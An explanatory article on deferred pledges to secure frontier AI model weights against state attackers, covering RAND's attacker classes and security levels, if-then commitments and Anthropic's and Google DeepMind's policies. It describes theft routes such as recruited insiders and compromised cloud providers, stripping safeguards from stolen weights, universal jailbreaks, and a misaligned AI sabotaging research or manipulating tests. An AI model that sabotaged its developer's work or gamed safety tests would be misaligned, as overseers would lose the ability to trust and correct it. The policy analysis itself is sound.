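# Deferred pledges to protect frontier AI model weights from state attackers

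## Model weights, state attackers and capability thresholds

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run and retrain the model without its developer's restrictions. Several AI developers have made deferred pledges, meaning they have said they will defend their weights against foreign intelligence services only once their models reach some higher level of ability. The best-known example concerned Anthropic's ASL-4 Security Standard, which the company never fully specified and replaced in February 2026 with a recommendation to the whole industry. Most of the vocabulary for judging such pledges comes from a single 2024 report by the research organisation RAND.

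### What a thief gets

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until it produces the right outputs. The trained model is those numbers, stored in files that total terabytes for the largest systems. A computer combines the numbers with a user's input to produce an answer.

RAND (2024) concentrated on weights because they are the product of nearly everything expensive in developing a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the data and algorithmic work. Rebuilding GPT-4 from scratch would require all of that. A government that stole the weights would still need the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) and computers to run it on, but neither is much of an obstacle. A thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put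 the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

Most safeguards stop working once a model's weights are stolen. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a thief could remove such safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. Filters and account monitoring run on the developer's own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy.

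Someone who steals a model's weights gets the original model, while distillation produces an approximation and still requires paying for a training run. In distillation, the imitator sends the model large numbers of questions and trains a different model on the replies. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accuse China-based AI companies of distilling American models.

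A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights the way it can change a stolen password. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with models that developers publish deliberately. Hosting sites can take the files down, but anyone who has already downloaded a copy keeps it, and the developer cannot force a fix onto that copy. An intelligence service that stole weights would also have no reason to admit it, and no outsider could check that it had deleted every copy. Newer models will reduce the stolen weights' commercial value more than their danger, since a model that could help build a weapon in the year of the theft can still help five years later.

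RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of outright theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

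### RAND's attackers and security levels

A state attacker is a government's intelligence or military service, or a group working for it, that tries to steal or alter model weights. Its effort can range from a routine phishing campaign to a project that occupies a large part of an agency for years. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) divides attackers of all kinds into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, and matches a security level to each, SL1 to SL5.

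| Attacker class | Size of the operation | Budget | What the attacker starts with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: can probably stop these |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | SL2: can probably stop most of these |
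| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, access to the company | SL3: can probably stop these |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people of varied professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications | SL4: can probably stop most of these |
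| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber powers | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: one could plausibly claim that it stops most of these |

The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 attacker can do everything an OC3 attacker can. RAND's levels measure protection only against theft, not against tampering with weights, which the definition of a state attacker also covers.

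A developer that "can probably stop" one state operation (RAND's word is "likely") is less likely to stop every operation in a series. Suppose, for illustration, that its defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping any single operation, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of stopping ten in a row is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Those are spread over many targets, but a developer with well-known weights should expect more than one. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, apparently on purpose, with "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" in place of "can likely thwart".

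A second ambiguity, which matters more for pledges, is whether "We will reach SL4" refers to the level's definition or its benchmark. The definition is an outcome (this class of attacker probably fails), and the benchmark is a list of measures that ought to produce it. The RAND team built the benchmarks by consulting experts, 32 of whom it interviewed, and warned readers against treating the benchmarks as a standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures already suffice against every attacker to the belief that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer could therefore install every item on the SL4 list and still fail to stop the attackers it had in mind.

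People still use the scale. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) relayed a Financial Times report from December 2026 that placed both companies at or just below level 3.

### Where SL4 ends and SL5 begins

The top two levels, OC4 and OC5, both concern states, often the same ones. The levels differ in how badly the government wants the target. If "years" means three years, the thousand people in an OC5 operation do 3,000 person-years of work, against 100 for OC4, with a hundred times the money. That scale is plausible given the size of the organisations involved. Christopher Wray, as director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, of whom a thousand would be under 1 percent.

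RAND's SL4 benchmark included four independent layers of security, hardware limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and confidential computing (chips that keep data encrypted even from the computer's operator). Its SL5 benchmark included eight such layers, a completely isolated network for weights outside production use, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, and hardware and software only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source. RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time of writing.

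A developer can choose which security level to build, but a foreign government decides which operation to mount against it, and is likely to give higher priority to better models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force of security engineers, adopts RAND's OC5 attacker unchanged and gives as a main use case a laboratory close to fully automating its own AI research. A developer that promises SL4 for its most powerful future models is therefore assuming that those models will attract only routine attention, which seems to me an especially weak assumption to leave unstated.

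### Three hard cases for "defending against states"

The RAND team also had experts score the feasibility of 38 ways of stealing weights, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic protections. Five of the scores are relevant to what a pledge to stop state attackers must cover.

| Route to the weights | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
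| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Going through a vendor with access to information | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A disgruntled researcher acting alone counts as OC3, so SL3 defences should stop that person. If a foreign intelligence service recruits the same researcher and provides money, tools and coaching, the operation falls in OC4 or OC5. Because the classes are cumulative, a company that promises to stop states but excludes recruited employees has promised less than SL4. It may also be unable to promise more on its own. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff vetting, with two people present for the most sensitive work. They regard this as the closest a private company can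 come to government security clearances, but leave open whether it is close enough.

A developer may keep its weights on a cloud provider's machines. Even if its own network is secure, it can then lose the weights through a technician or administrator at the firm that runs the data centre. RAND wrote its measures for AI developers to carry out themselves, and the SL3 benchmark already calls for suppliers whose security is on a par with the developer's. Confidential computing should help, since the provider's staff would see only encrypted data. But Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in the commercial chips, whose makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. A pledge to protect the developer's own systems from state attackers therefore covers much less than a pledge to protect the weights wherever they are stored.

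A state that spends years on one target is at or near OC5 by the numbers, and an SL4 promise doesn't cover OC5. The budget ceilings may also understate the threat because, as RAND pointed out, states reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so one more operation costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer. Patient attackers are a particular problem for deferred pledges, since most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. An attacker who enters while security is at SL3 may still be inside when the developer reaches its capability threshold and starts on SL4. The developer then has to find and remove the intruder as well as build the new defenses.

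### If-then commitments and deferred pledges

The pledges are a type of if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky set out the general form of these commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay the model if it needs more time to prepare them. Capability X is called a tripwire, or capability threshold.

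Karnofsky's worked example shows how detailed such a pledge can be. The tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious novice well enough that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The notes suggest defining the novice as someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a substantial chance as one above 10 percent. Once a model can do this, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model.

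Deferred pledges are attractive because people who disagree about the future can sign the same text. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect the protections then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive gives up little more than the cost of some testing. But testing is hard, because a model may fail if the testers prompt it badly, or pass because it has memorised similar problems. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with the protections due when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. He also allows for an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a rival outside the system is close to building something more capable.

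A developer can add misuse filters any time before release, but weight protections have to be working before training produces a dangerous model, because the model is worth stealing as soon as it exists. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) therefore separated the risks of deploying a model from those of "merely possessing" one. The policy tied tiers of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to capability thresholds.

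A deferred pledge is an if-then commitment to a protection that does not exist yet. The developer promises to have the protection in place when a future threshold is reached, and in the meantime it has to build the protection or work out how to. The time between deciding on a level of security and achieving it is the lead time, and the pledge works only if the threshold is further away than that. Deferred pledges can be more specific than the promises companies made earlier, at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, where the text referred to "robust security controls" for unreleased weights.

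### What a complete pledge would state

An outsider who wants to know later whether a developer kept its word needs six pieces of information.

The first part of a pledge is the trigger, which specifies the capability, the test used to measure it and the size of the buffer. "Automated research" could mean a model that writes most of a company's code or one that replaces its best research team, and the two might arrive years apart. The second part is the attacker. "States" is too loose, as the hard cases show, but citing OC4 or OC5 and addressing recruited employees and suppliers removes most of the ambiguity. The third part is the standard the developer will meet against that attacker, which can be a list of measures or a result that testers can try to disprove.

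A pledge also needs a date by which the protections will work. A developer can't schedule the construction of a secure facility around "when we reach the threshold", and may recognise the threshold only after crossing it. Someone also has to check whether the developer has kept the pledge. Karnofsky expected the success of if-then commitments to depend on qualified outside auditors and, eventually, on regulation, because voluntary promises are unlikely to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. The last element is what happens if the developer fails to keep the pledge, which could be a pause in training, deletion of the weights, a public admission, or nothing.

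Here is an invented pledge with all six parts:

> If a model completes half of a fixed set of research projects without help, each of which takes our staff a month, we will protect its weights, wherever we keep them, against standard operations by leading states (RAND's OC4), including operations that recruit our employees. We will implement the SL4 benchmark in full. The protections will be working before we train any model that we forecast could pass the test, and by 1 June 2028 at the latest. An outside team with experience of state intrusions will try to take the weights and will publish the result. If the team succeeds, or if we miss the date, we will delete any such models we hold and train none until a repeat attempt fails.

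The text is open to several objections. The threshold of one half may be too high, a company might elicit less capability from its model than a thief would, and nothing in the text protects against an OC5 campaign. But the text is specific enough that an outsider can point to the clause that needs changing and, in June 2028, check whether the company did what it said.

Now an invented pledge with two parts:

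> As our models become able to automate AI research, we will strengthen our security to address state attackers.

The pledge specifies only a trigger and an attacker, both loosely defined. The company could meet it by buying a better firewall. It could even cite the RAND experts who thought that the SL3 measures suffice against everyone, make some small improvement to its existing security, and declare the work finished. Nobody outside the company could show that it had broken the pledge.

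## Anthropic's ASL-4 pledge from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, but did not firmly commit to all six parts of a pledge against state attackers in any of them. It came closest in the first version, where it mentioned every part but offered most of them as guesses. Over the next two years it defined the trigger more carefully but said almost nothing about the defence. In 2026 it first named a level of defence, RAND's SL4, but as a recommendation to the whole industry.

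| Part of the pledge | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026): Anthropic's own plan | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026): recommendation to all developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A guess, with a promise to define it | One threshold for weapons, one for AI research | One threshold for weapons, one for AI research | Same as the plan |
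| Attacker | States with help from employees (a guess) | "State-level adversaries" | The "best-resourced attackers", as a subject of research | Teams with the backing of top-tier states; insiders with full access |
| Standard | Theft "prohibitively costly", with sample measures (a guess) | Left for "a future update" | ASL-3 for weapons; research projects for AI research | A strong argument, probably requiring about SL4 |
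| Date | Before training goes past the threshold | Before training or deploying the model | None in the policy | None |
| Checker | External auditors (a guess) | Not settled for ASL-4 | An outside reviewer of the Risk Reports, once AI passes the research threshold | Third parties, ideally |
| If the developer fails | It pauses training | It may not train or deploy, as a general rule | It explains itself in a Risk Report | Nothing, unless separate commitments about rivals apply |

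### Version 1.0: a guess at ASL-4 and a promise to define it

In September 2023 Anthropic rated its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. For the next level, ASL-3, Anthropic (2023) committed to security good enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could not do so "without significant expense". The commitment on states is hard to test because Anthropic gave no figure. It still set some standard against a state that targeted Anthropic specifically, and by early 2025 Anthropic had no such standard.

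Anthropic sketched a much more demanding ASL-4, at which theft would be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors" even if a significant number of employees, and the model itself, helped the thief. The proposed measures included buildings that meet intelligence agencies' physical security standards, software protection fit for top-secret material, confidential computing, and tests by hired attackers who start with privileged internal accounts. External auditors would verify the results. RAND's benchmarks, published the next year, placed top-secret-level protection under SL5, so on that item at least the sketch went further than a promise to meet SL4. The clause about employees also covered the hard case of recruited staff.

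Anthropic also guessed at what would trigger ASL-4. A model might belong at that level if AI had become the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as biological weapons, if the model could copy itself and survive in the real world, or if its weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". The last condition concerns theft most directly, since the thief would want the weights to build better AI, and a government would have the most use for them.

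Very little of this was a promise. Anthropic warned that its ideas about higher levels were "likely to bear little resemblance to the final version". It compared the scheme to building an aeroplane in flight, and thought that definitions of distant levels written in 2023 would almost certainly not last. But it did set a deadline for replacing these guesses, committing in the policy's general statement to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

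The operative clauses are narrower than that sentence. Before it first trained an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to decide which capabilities would count as ASL-4 and how to test for warning signs of them. It did not have to settle the security measures by then. If a model in training came close to ASL-4, Anthropic would pause training until it had written ASL-4 into the policy and put the security measures in place.

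That order of events has a flaw because, according to the same document, Anthropic expected ASL-4 security to need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". A company that starts to specify such work when a model is already close to dangerous must stop training for years or change its policy. The early definition could have prevented this, but only if it had included the defences as well as the tests.

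### Version 2.0: outcomes in place of measures

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect in October 2024. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said it was keeping its central promise not to train or deploy a model without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The new version redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards rather than a class of model, and linked each capability threshold to the safeguards that a model past it would need.

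The bigger change for security was in how Anthropic described its safeguards. In 2023 it had committed to themes such as strict software inventories, vetted hardware suppliers and searches of its premises for intruders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the ASL-3 requirements became "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" in version 2.0. Anthropic would state the overall standard and what it had to show to meet it, but could change the specific measures.

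Anthropic moved the kind of detail found in its 2023 policy to a web page, which listed 17 security controls planned for ASL-3 under the label "non-binding descriptions". For example, more than one person would have to authorise access to the weights, staff computers would run only approved software, and the network would contain fake model weights as bait for intruders. Outsiders could learn more from this page than from the 2023 policy, but Anthropic could leave out half the controls without breaking a commitment.

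Version 2.0 also introduced lists of the attackers that ASL-3 did and did not cover. As Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) worded them five months later, ASL-3 covers activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It also covers state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, whether through new attack methods or a compromised insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, which Anthropic had already excluded in 2023.

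This puts the limit of ASL-3 roughly below OC4 on RAND's scale. ASL-3 should protect the weights when an intelligence service sends the same phishing email to ten thousand companies, but it does not cover an attack in which the service has a hundred people spend a year trying to get into Anthropic. This describes the attacker, the second part of a pledge, far better than "significant expense" because a reader can tell which attacks count, though it is a lower standard than the one it replaced.

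Anthropic's reason for excluding these attackers was that further tests, run before it relied on ASL-3, should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This reasoning is sound for a government with its own weapons scientists, which gains little from a model that can help an undergraduate. It is weaker once others get the weights. A state could pass stolen weights to a group it sponsors or lose them to other hackers, and those people might gain a great deal.

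The ASL-3 standard also required Anthropic to map the likely attacks, commission independent tests by well-known expert attackers, and document how its models would meet the standard on a partner's machines as well as its own. Anthropic expected security and related work to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its staff. The standard was a usable template for a deferred pledge because it included named attackers, a result to demonstrate, and testers to try to disprove it, but Anthropic never filled in the same template for ASL-4.

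### Version 2.1: two thresholds and "a future update"

In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic set out which capabilities would require protection against states. A model would reach the first threshold, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for instance by designing new ones. It would reach the second, AI R&D-5, if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of AI capabilities. A lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, required only ASL-3 security and applied to a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic.

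CBRN-4 has some logic as a trigger for protection against state attackers. While a model can help only amateurs, the attackers to worry about are amateurs and the criminals who might supply them. Once it can help a government's weapons programme, governments have a reason to steal it. The trigger therefore coincides with the threat from states, as the deferral requires.

Anthropic's policy did not specify what the ASL-4 Security Standard required. For CBRN-4, Anthropic wrote that it expected to require the ASL-4 standards and planned to explain "what those entail in a future update". For AI R&D-5, it said more firmly that ASL-4 security was necessary "at minimum", and added in brackets that this standard "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". That phrase is the fullest account of the standard that Anthropic put into its policy after 2023. It doesn't distinguish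 a standard state operation from a top-priority one, and it doesn't mention recruited employees or cloud providers. Anthropic did say that AI R&D-5 might need something higher than ASL-4. It evidently saw that the thresholds differed in how badly a state would want the model, but it had not described ASL-4 well enough to show what a higher standard would add.

In the same version, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define the next level early. It explained in the policy's changelog that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so defining tests for each level in advance would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

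This argument is reasonable for tests, because a model might become dangerous in biology years before it could speed up AI research, or the other way round, and a single "ASL-4 evaluation" would then make little sense. But it doesn't apply to security, because both thresholds in version 2.1 led to the same ASL-4 Security Standard, so Anthropic had only one standard to define.

Anthropic did set a new deadline for describing the safeguards, "as soon as feasible, and at minimum before training or deploying any model" past the threshold. It could meet this deadline harmlessly by working in private for years and publishing the ASL-4 standard the same week it finished building the defences. It could also meet it by publishing the standard the evening before a training run, without having built any of the defences. In either case, outsiders would see no standard until the last moment. Karnofsky's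 buffer guards against the second case, as early publication of the standard would have.

Whether Anthropic broke its 2023 promise depends on which wording of it one applies. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) presents Claude Opus 4 as the first model released under ASL-3. By then the policy included the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds, so Anthropic had at least named the capabilities that would lead to ASL-4, as the narrow clauses required. But it had not defined ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, which the general statement required. Anthropic had also cancelled the promise some weeks before the public could check whether it had been kept.

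In versions 2.1 and 2.2, Anthropic still described its required safeguards as achievable "with sufficient investment and advance planning", and said it would urge the whole industry to adopt them.

### Version 2.2: ASL-3 stops covering insiders with access

In version 2.1, ASL-3 covered attacks by employees, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) changed a footnote to extend the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

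The terms "basic" and "sophisticated" describe an insider's access, not their skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. An engineer with such access counts as sophisticated even if they have never broken into anything. ASL-3 no longer covered sophisticated insiders, the people who could most easily take the weights, though it still covered basic insiders such as receptionists, recruiters and salespeople.

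The amendment changed less for state attackers than it seems to. The main text of version 2.1 had already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic through "insider compromise", although a footnote excluded only the highly sophisticated cases. Version 2.2 resolved this inconsistency by keeping the wider exclusion. The amendment did narrow the protection required against insiders with no government behind them. SL3 covers a lone employee with access, so after May 2025 a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

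Anthropic gave a reason in the changelog for each threshold that called for ASL-3. For weapons, the danger comes from many people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats all of a model's restrictions, than from theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them did not change the risk much. For AI research, the main worry was that a model might sabotage Anthropic's work from inside, which does not require stealing the model.

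The comparison with jailbreaks is probably right about frequency, since people find jailbreaks all the time and there is no confirmed public case of an employee stealing frontier weights. But it omits the difference in consequences. A developer can patch a jailbreak, sometimes within hours, while an employee who posts the weights online permanently gives everyone a model without safeguards. The small number of possible thieves is not very reassuring either, because an outsider needs only one of them.

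In the table of version 2.2, Anthropic still required the ASL-3 Security Standard for AI R&D-4. That standard is meant to prevent theft, so the requirement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the threats at that threshold had little to do with theft. If theft was a concern, the employees best placed to commit it were a concern too.

The old footnote ended with a commitment to improve protection against insiders "as a part of our ASL-4 preparations". The new one refers to preparations for "higher security levels" instead. The change may be editorial, but it removed one of the few places where Anthropic had tied a concrete task to ASL-4. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first put a model under ASL-3. On its policy page, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". In its published reasons, it discussed only which threats matter and did not say whether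 it could have met the previous wording.

### Versions 3.0 to 3.4: a plan and a recommendation

Anthropic never issued the promised update on ASL-4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite that removed ASL-4 as a future standard. Anthropic kept the term ASL for protections it already had. For everything beyond those, it made a table listing each threshold with Anthropic's own plan and its recommendations to all frontier developers.

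The company attributed the split to competition, arguing that one cautious developer achieves little if the others carry on. It said it would pursue the recommendations through example, research and lobbying, but that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, adjusting both thresholds among other things, but did not change the wording on state-level security. Version 3.4 was still the latest on its policy page in mid-November.

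| Capability | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation on security | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on the attackers | No statement |
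| Opportunities for a misaligned AI system to commit sabotage with lasting effects | Describe the systems, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | Internal controls on the AI system; no level of protection against thieves | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Security research, full logging of AI development, tests of the model's behaviour, Risk Reports with outside review | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", plus controls on insiders with full access | Only that it will broadly "lead the industry" |

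In the right-hand column of the first and third rows, Anthropic wrote that it expects to meet its own recommendation, with a caveat about attackers who adapt or AI systems that learn to manipulate tests. It did not write this in the second and fourth rows, the only ones that include SL4. Anthropic has recommended SL4 for dangerous models without promising or predicting that it will reach SL4 itself, a distinction that is easy to miss when skimming the table.

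The first row adds little protection against state attackers. It keeps the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic put in place in 2025, with the same exclusions, and the recommendation is only to defend against opportunists.

The second row largely overlaps with the old CBRN-4. A model now meets the threshold if it would let a well-funded team develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred people in the world who know how. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had expected to require ASL-4 security at CBRN-4. Its own plan is now to apply ASL-3 more widely, research the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise governments on how to spot them. This is the clearest downgrade in the table, because the old expectation covered a whole class of attacker that the new plan does not, for similar models.

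The SL4 recommendation in that row is also conditional, because the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible governance regime". In the row on research, Anthropic says that companies and states inside such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. So if the United States and China both joined an agreement with real enforcement, a developer might satisfy the recommendation with less than SL4. Without such an agreement, Chinese intelligence remains the attacker to plan for.

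The third row covers sabotage by the AI system itself, so it sets no standard for preventing theft. It overlaps with the state problem in one respect, because a state attacker may want to alter weights rather than copy them, which would also produce a model with hidden goals. The recommended monitoring and code review might catch some of that.

The fourth row is the successor to AI R&D-5, and its recommendation is the most complete description of state-level defence that Anthropic has written since 2023. The recommended standard is a strong argument that no team, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. It also covers the unauthorised modification of models, which RAND's levels don't address, and malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic had removed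 these insiders from ASL-3 in version 2.2, and the new document doesn't oblige anyone to defend against them.

However, the recommended level, SL4, doesn't quite achieve the recommended result, because it doesn't cover the top-priority campaigns that a model able to automate AI research is likely to attract. In 2025 Anthropic thought that this threshold might need more than ASL-4. A developer that took the sentence about top-tier states seriously would probably end up closer to SL5.

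Anthropic's plan for the same row begins with "moonshot R&D for security", projects to explore unconventional ways of reaching "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". Anthropic can keep this promise even if the research fails. The dates are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets Anthropic calls public goals and not hard commitments. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched the projects. The second item, which Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, would do more in the near term. Anthropic would log all critical work on AI development and have AI systems search the logs for intruders and for suspicious behaviour by staff. That should make theft harder for a recruited employee, though the monitoring could detect a theft without preventing it.

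The new policy improves on the old one in one respect. In each Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it believes it is meeting the associated standards. Anthropic should therefore tell readers directly whether it has something like SL4 when it needs it, whereas readers of the old policy had to wonder what ASL-4 was.

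Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the finding on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. If the ASL-4 pledge had still been in force, a similar finding under AI R&D-5 would have required security against state attackers. Under version 3.4, the finding makes the fourth row of the table apply, including the research projects and the logging.

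### Lists of controls or strong arguments

The SL4 recommendation differs from the old standards in form as well as in who has to follow it. A developer meets it by making "a strong argument" that its security is good enough. In an appendix, Anthropic explained that it had found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for future capability levels. It prefers to state what sort of argument a developer should make and which actors the argument should address.

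This argument has merit because the experts behind RAND's benchmarks disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5, so any list of measures for those levels is partly a guess. For example, Anthropic's own 2023 sketch included confidential computing, which relies on commercial chips that are not built to resist physical attacks. A company required to follow the sketch could have bought the chips and met the requirement, yet remained exposed to a technician with physical access to them. The requirement would also have used money and staff that could have gone to something better.

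In 2023 Anthropic had also committed to evaluate its models every three months. It concluded that this schedule pushed its teams to run tests often instead of improving them, and in version 2.0 it doubled the interval to six months.

The objection to relying on arguments is that a developer can always judge its own argument to be strong. No agreed measure of strength exists, and the people who judge it have a stake in the result. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic concedes part of this in the policy, writing that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

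Precise rules have a virtue that shows up only when a company breaks them. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety margin it had promised, a sixfold buffer in effective computing power. These are small failures, and it is to Anthropic's credit that it published them. It could identify them because the policy contained the numbers three and six. Nobody will ever report that a strong argument was three days late. (Anthropic's remedy in both cases was to relax the rule, which suggests that precise rules don't last long when the company that must follow them can also rewrite them.)

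Anthropic's complaint about rigidity also fits the first version of its policy much better than the versions it replaced in 2026. In October 2024 it moved ASL-3 away from prescribed measures. For the next sixteen months, the ASL-3 standard specified the attackers to defend against, the result to achieve, and testing by independent experts who would try to break in. Karnofsky's model pledge also requires a result without listing measures. Anthropic could have written ASL-4 the same way in one paragraph, without prescribing particular technology.

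The objection to lists explains why Anthropic would not publish a catalogue of ASL-4 controls, but not why it turned a commitment into a recommendation. Because that decision concerns who is bound rather than how to describe security, its justification depends on the competition argument alone.

The value of a strong argument therefore depends on who besides Anthropic judges it. Anthropic wants third parties, ultimately regulators, to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. In the meantime, it has promised external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers models past the AI research threshold. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish their criticism, but a bad review has no automatic consequence.

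The first results are moderately encouraging, because outside readers learned something that Anthropic's own argument would not have revealed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but publicly disagreed with Anthropic in thinking it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR was free to disclose any removals.

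METR was examining how fast AI research is speeding up, which is its speciality. An argument that a foreign intelligence service cannot steal the weights should be reviewed by someone with different expertise, preferably someone who has spent years on the attacking side. Anthropic's criteria for choosing reviewers cover expertise in testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities and tendencies. The policy allows Anthropic to divide a report among reviewers with different backgrounds, so it could give the security chapters to such a person, but it does not have to.

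## The highest security levels in other developers' frameworks

Google DeepMind recommends RAND's SL4, the same top level as Anthropic, for AI that can automate AI research, and it too leaves itself room to do less. OpenAI makes a firmer promise to halt development at its highest capability threshold, but it has not published the security controls that would let work resume. Most other developers are vague about which attackers they would protect against, which security standard they would meet, or both.

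### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026 and still listed that version as its newest in July. The framework contains five "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each.

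| Capability level | What the model can do | Recommended security | Google DeepMind's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) | Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm | Level 2+ | The people it helps most are unlikely to manage a theft at the OC3 level |
| Cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe harm | Level 2+ | States may want it, but defenders can automate and society can adapt |
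| Manipulation | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | Level 2+ | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
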